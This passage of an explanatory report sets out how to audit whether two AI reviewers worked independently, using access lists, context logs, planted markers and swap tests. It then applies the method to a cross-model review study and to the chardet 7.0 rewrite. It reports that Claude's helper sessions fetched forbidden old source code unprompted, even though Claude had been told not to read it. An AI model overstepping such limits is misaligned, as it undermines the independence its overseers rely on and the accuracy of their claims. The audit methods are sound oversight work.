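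These values of q apply once the notes are in B's context. Over many reviews, q is the chance that the notes get in multiplied by the chance that B then copies them. If B opens the notes in 4% of reviews and copies them in 48% of those cases, q is about 0.02, and the chance that a defect remains after two passes rises only from 2.2% to 2.3%. For ordinary reviews, shared training may do far more damage than occasional leaks. But the higher figure applies to any review in which the person in charge knows there was a leak.

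### What a dependent reviewer still adds

A second reviewer still has some value after a leak. In the copying model, B catches 35% of the defects that A misses even at q = 0.5. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about their own result, which showed that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts but did not show that it fails to work.

Ron and colleagues measured this benefit by combining their programs in groups of three and taking a majority vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. Much of that drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Still, 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models also improved reliability, but by less than half of what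 would be expected if the models failed independently.

Adding independent reviewers does not always improve the verdict. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one data set, however, a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. On the other data set, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

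How much a dependent reviewer adds also varies with how the results are combined. In the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy, and weaker models probably did too. A review can avoid part of this problem because the person in charge can check each reported defect against the submission, so one correct finding is enough even if every other reviewer missed it. A review that reports no defects gives that person nothing to check, so its value depends much more on independent errors.

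Showing one model another's work can also correct mistakes. Among the answers that Hao and colleagues counted as conformity, 349 changed from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong. When the copies could also read each other's reasoning, they were right on 45.9% of the disputed questions, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. Yet their majority vote across all 4,900 questions did not improve; it was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions.

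A team that wants both benefits can have B finish and save its review before reading A's notes. If B then revises the review, the saved version still shows what B found on its own.

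## Checking a claim that two models worked independently

A reader can't tell from a finished review whether the reviewer had seen the author's notes. An auditor can often find out more by listing what each model could access, reading the record of what entered each context, searching that record for markers placed before the run, and rerunning the models with the withheld files changed to see whether the output changes. The auditor can list access and read records after the original run if the team kept them.

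The procedure tests only whether information stayed apart. Showing that the models make independent errors requires a separate measurement on items with known answers.

### List what each model could reach

The list for model B includes the folders its tools can open, version history, environment variables, network addresses, tool servers, shared memory and the people who write its prompts. The auditor should work from the settings of the actual run, such as the list of mounted folders and the name of B's account, because a description written afterwards may leave out whatever its writer overlooked at the time.

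A simple test is to put a harmless file next to A's notes and try to open it from inside B's environment. The auditor should repeat this with each of B's tools, because a tool server may run outside the container that limits everything else.

If every route is closed, B could not have read the notes, however it behaved. An open route shows only that B could have read them. The list may also omit a route nobody thought of, and the settings may have changed since the run.

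Training also belongs on the list, because B's training data probably includes the source code of a popular public library, though it can't include notes that A wrote last week.

### Read the full record

The record should contain everything the harness sent to the model, including instruction files, tool results, saved memories and summaries of earlier conversation. It should also cover any helper sessions B started. A list of opened files is not enough, because a search can return lines from a file B never opened. B's own account of what it read cannot replace this record either.

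Few teams keep such a record unless they plan to. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, advises contributors who use AI to archive their prompts and interactions alongside the source code, according to Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work* (2026).

If even one sentence from A's notes appears in B's context, that proves a breach. If none appears, that is good evidence that B did not receive the text, provided the record is complete. To check that it is, the auditor can compare the number of logged calls with the model provider's usage records, which should reveal a missing session. Paraphrases are harder to find, so someone who knows A's notes has to read the record. That person should not write any more prompts for B.

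### Search for markers

A marker is a random string, say 16 letters and digits, that appears nowhere else. The person in charge puts a different one in each withheld file after A has finished, so that A can't copy it into the submission. Long files need several, because a search may return only one line of the file. If a marker turns up in B's context, it shows which file's text got in.

Not finding the marker proves less than finding it, because B may have received a line without the marker or a summary that dropped it. Most of the leaks classified in the AgentLeak study were paraphrases, which a random string would usually not survive. A plausible but false detail is more likely to survive. For example, the notes could mention a broken scale at one clinic, which B would have no other reason to bring up. The person in charge should keep a list of such details and remove them later, so that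 nobody takes them for facts.

The auditor should search B's contexts as well as its reviews, because B can read a file without repeating the marker. The auditor should also place a marker in a test session to confirm that the search finds it.

### Change the withheld files and compare

The swap test checks noninterference directly. The auditor keeps the submission fixed, replaces A's notes or the answer key with a different version, and runs B again. If the replacement changes B's reviews, information is reaching B, even if nobody can find the route.

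Two reviews of the same submission will differ anyway, so comparing one pair is useless. The auditor needs many runs with each version and a measure chosen in advance, such as the share of reviews that question the excluded clinics. With n runs per version and a share p near the middle of the range, the margin of error for the difference at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

When the share is 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two versions is 20 percentage points with 50 runs per version and 10 points with 200. If B opens the notes in 4% of runs, swapping them can change the share by at most four points, and reducing the margin to that size would take about 1,200 runs per version.

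A distinctive wrong answer makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the data give 41.8 and the auditor changes the key to 47.3. B is very unlikely to reach 47.3 by itself, so even one review with that figure needs an explanation. The test still misses any leaked information that B read but did not use.

The auditor should also deliberately give B the notes in some runs. If this doesn't affect the chosen measure, a result of "no difference" is not evidence that the models worked independently.

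Swapping a file doesn't change what the model learned from an older copy in training, or a prompt that someone wrote after reading the original notes. The test also measures the setup as it is now, which may differ from the run in question if the provider has since updated the model.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor checks n independent runs and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

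(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is close to 3/n. This is the upper limit on the breach rate at 95% confidence.

| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Two hundred runs without a breach are consistent with a breach rate of up to about 1.5%. One breach in 200 runs would raise that limit to about 2.4%.

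The calculation assumes that the check catches every breach. If it catches only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(nd). For example, if a marker search catches half of all breaches, 200 clean runs put the limit at 3%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and use the same setup as the real work. Two hundred reviews of one tidy submission are weak evidence about how often breaches occur when a submission has undefined abbreviations.

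### A study of cross-model review

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* discloses an unusual amount about its records, so it is a good test of the procedure. It reuses the 30 pieces from Song's *Cross-Context Review*, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces and, according to Song's logs, also planted the errors in separate sessions. The study ran ten kinds of review three times each on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. Claude did four kinds of review, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models did the other six.

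The key comparison is between Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4, two reviewers that were supposed to see only the finished piece. In the first run, a scoring program credited Claude with finding 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 with finding 64. If their detections were independent, they would share about 24 (150 × 56/150 × 64/150).

| Result for a planted error | Observed | Expected if independent |
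|---|---|---|
| Both found it | 35 | 24 |
| Only Claude found it | 21 | 32 |
| Only GPT-5.4 found it | 29 | 40 |
| Neither found it | 65 | 54 |

The two reviews therefore had more finds and more misses in common than independent reviews would. But this doesn't show that one reviewer had seen the other's work, because the same thing happens when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose Claude finds 65% of the easier half of the 150 errors and 10% of the harder half, while GPT-5.4 finds 70% and 15%. Even if the reviewers are independent within each half, they will find about 56 and 64 errors and share about 35, which matches the observed result.

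Some types of error in the experiment were harder to find than others. Across all its fresh-session reviews, Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of those where the work ignored its practical context. GPT-5.4, when it also saw the original request, found 58% and 26%. On a rough calculation, differences between the five types of error would raise the expected overlap by about 17%, but the observed overlap was 46% higher than independence would predict. The rest could come from differences within each type, similar training, or a leak, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

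Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh Claude sessions. GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer, so the gap doesn't show that using a different model helps. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. The mixed pair's count also used Claude's first run, in which Claude found more errors than in its other two runs (37 and 29).

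### What the study's records support

GPT-5.4 worked through Codex, which can read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was. The study's answer records describe each error and give the correction, so GPT-5.4 could have read the answers if the directory contained those records. The directory might also have contained the original requests or earlier reviews.

The list of what GPT-5.4 could reach is therefore incomplete on the most important point. Song kept the raw output of these reviews but reports no log of the files the agent opened. The only check was whether any finding mentioned an identifier or file from the answer records. None did, but Song acknowledges that this does not rule out access. A reviewer could use the answer records without needing to mention their identifiers.

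GPT-5.4 missed 86 of the 150 errors, which is some evidence that it did not use the key heavily. But occasional use would barely change the score. If GPT-5.4 normally finds two of the five errors in a piece, reading the key for two of the 30 pieces would help it find only six more errors. An auditor could ask Song for the results of each session, which are available on request, and look closely at any review that found all five errors.

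The Claude reviews have no raw output because the session that ran them copied the results into files, and nobody recorded the prompts that the reviewers actually received. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song excluded one run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. That run was not one of the fresh-session reviews, but Song describes the remaining Claude records as unverified. Those reviews also ran inside a coding agent, so the auditor should ask about their working directory.

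The counts still accurately describe the stored reviews, but they can't show that GPT-5.4 saw only the finished piece. It is safer to say that its prompt contained only the finished piece and that its findings don't visibly refer to the answer records. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Song called it directly through an API and the prompt survives as sent. Song could get similar evidence for GPT-5.4 by repeating its 30 reviews in folders that contain only the piece under review.

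### The dispute over chardet 7.0

The rewrite of the Python library chardet has much better records. Blanchard released version 7.0.0 in early March 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, replacing the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Two days later Mark Pilgrim, who created the library, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

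Blanchard replied that the strict separation of a traditional clean room "did not exist here", but that the new code was independent anyway. He relied mainly on three pieces of evidence that support different claims: the instruction to Claude, the empty repository and a low similarity score.

Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code or use code under the old licence. This instruction proves what Blanchard intended but not that Claude complied, and the transcripts show that Claude didn't always do so.

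Starting from an empty repository proves that the new project did not begin as an edited copy of the old one. Blanchard made a stronger claim in reply, that the work had started "with no access to the old source tree". But the old code was on the same computer, so Blanchard had to refuse a helper session's attempt to search it on the first day. According to Blanchard, Claude stopped looking there once the new repository was in a folder that did not share a parent with the old one. The code was still available online, and Claude later fetched it from GitHub. An auditor who listed every way to reach the old code would have found this one before the work began.

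Some of the evidence was public from the start. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, pointed out that the project's plan had Claude consult an old file listing character sets. Blanchard later explained this was deliberate, because the new version had to classify encodings the same way as version 6.

Blanchard compared versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting. Average similarity between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was 0.04%, while most earlier pairs of consecutive versions averaged more than 80%. The maximum score, which measures the matching code as a share of the smaller version, was 1.30% between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. This is strong evidence that Claude did not copy long passages and change the names.

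A low similarity score is much weaker evidence about how Claude arrived at the code. Corbet notes that a translation of chardet into Lisp would score very low, yet most people would say it derived from the original. Blanchard's own figures also show that average similarity can be low even when a new version clearly builds on the old one. The average between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.30% because version 6 had added a great deal of new material, but the maximum was still 80% because the detection code had carried over unchanged.

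Blanchard also used Git to look for surviving lines by Pilgrim and found none. That test has a similar limit, because Git records who committed a line. It attributes all 3,931 lines of the new version to Blanchard, although Claude wrote them.

A second comparison tool found some overlap in the main detector file, including a method for counting empty bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that any encoding detector would need these. Version 7 also replaced dozens of detectors running in parallel with a sequence of 12 stages, which is a stronger argument that its design is new. Still, someone who knows the old design well could produce a new one by deliberately avoiding it.

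### What the transcripts add

Blanchard later published every session of the rewrite without redactions, so anyone can check the account. The sessions show more contact with the old code than the first reply suggested.

Blanchard requested much of that contact. Claude read the character-set file and two files used to prepare training data, which Blanchard had mostly or entirely written. It also read an old interface file to compare function names and settings. The most serious contact was with the 567-line file, which helper sessions fetched without being asked. They took a default threshold, a table of renamed encodings and details of how some options behaved from it. Git attributes 510 of the lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim, but Blanchard concedes that the file contains design patterns inherited from Mozilla, whose detector Pilgrim had converted to Python.

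The log also supports a narrower claim in Blanchard's favour. The files that did the detection in the old version never entered Claude's context during the rewrite, and the new detection engine was already finished when Claude read the 567-line file. An auditor can check both points against the transcripts and the commit dates.

A transcript cannot show what Blanchard remembered after more than 12 years of maintaining the library, how that knowledge affected the requirements, or what Claude drew from the old code in its training data. Claude's mistakes in describing the library from memory suggest that it was not reciting the source, but a model can reuse a design without remembering every line. Clearing Claude's context or moving the old files would not have removed what Blanchard remembered or what Claude had learned in training.

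### Where the chardet dispute stands

The legal question was different from the question of independence. By Blanchard's account, the usual US test for copyright infringement requires both access to the original and substantial similarity to it. Under that test, a program can be lawful even if its author knew the original well. A clean room is one way to defend against an accusation of copying, but it isn't legally required.

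Some experts have accepted this reasoning. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, told a Fedora mailing list in March 2026 that nothing had persuaded him that version 7 was a copy or derivative work. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker says this is probably right about copyright, although Blanchard's knowledge of the old code made a true clean room impossible. Others side with Pilgrim. The Build's *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* argues that nothing Blanchard did with Claude gave him the right to change the licence.

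Neither side has formally won. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 March Blanchard moved all the 7.x releases to 0BSD, an even more permissive licence, after Fontana questioned whether anyone can hold copyright in code that an AI wrote. Development continued despite Pilgrim's objection, and chardet reached version 7.6.0 in August. Beasley (2026), who packages the library for the Linux distribution Fedora, said in March that Fedora could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while.

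No court appears to have ruled on the rewrite. In September 2026 a US appeals court rejected one claim, about the removal of copyright notices, against GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. But National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* stresses that the judges left open whether AI-generated code can infringe copyright.

Similar claims are already appearing with less evidence. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of free programs modelled on seven Adobe applications. Its developer reportedly built them with Claude Opus 5.5 and calls them clean-room reimplementations. Adobe's source code isn't public, so the model is less likely to have learned it in training than to have learned chardet's. But Guadamuz notes that nobody yet knows whether the claimed process stands up to scrutiny. When Guadamuz asked Opus 5.5 about its abilities, it answered that it can't always tell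 whether its code resembles code from its training, so it can't certify the result either.

### Choosing the wording

A team should claim no more than its evidence supports. For chardet, it is accurate to say that Claude was told not to read the old code. If the published transcripts are complete, it is also accurate to say that the old detection files did not enter Claude's context during the rewrite. It is false to say that Claude had no access to the old code.

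The table applies the same approach to model B, from the weakest wording to the strongest. The wordings about 200 runs and replaced notes describe how the setup behaves in tests, so a claim about one review also needs that review's record. If the withheld material was public before B's training ended, even the strongest wording covers only what B could read during the job.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
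|---|---|
| "B was told not to read A's notes." | The instruction as the harness sent it, for every session |
| "B's review shows no sign of A's notes." | A search of everything B wrote, by someone who knows the notes |
| "A's notes did not enter B's context in this run." | A complete record of what every session received, checked for markers and paraphrases |
| "We found no breach in 200 runs, so the rate is probably below 1.5%." | A complete record of each run, independent runs and the same setup as the real work |
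| "Replacing A's notes made no measurable difference to B's reviews." | A swap test with its margin of error, plus runs in which B received the notes on purpose |
| "B could not have read A's notes." | A list of every route to the notes, the control that closed each one, and a test of those controls at the time of the run |
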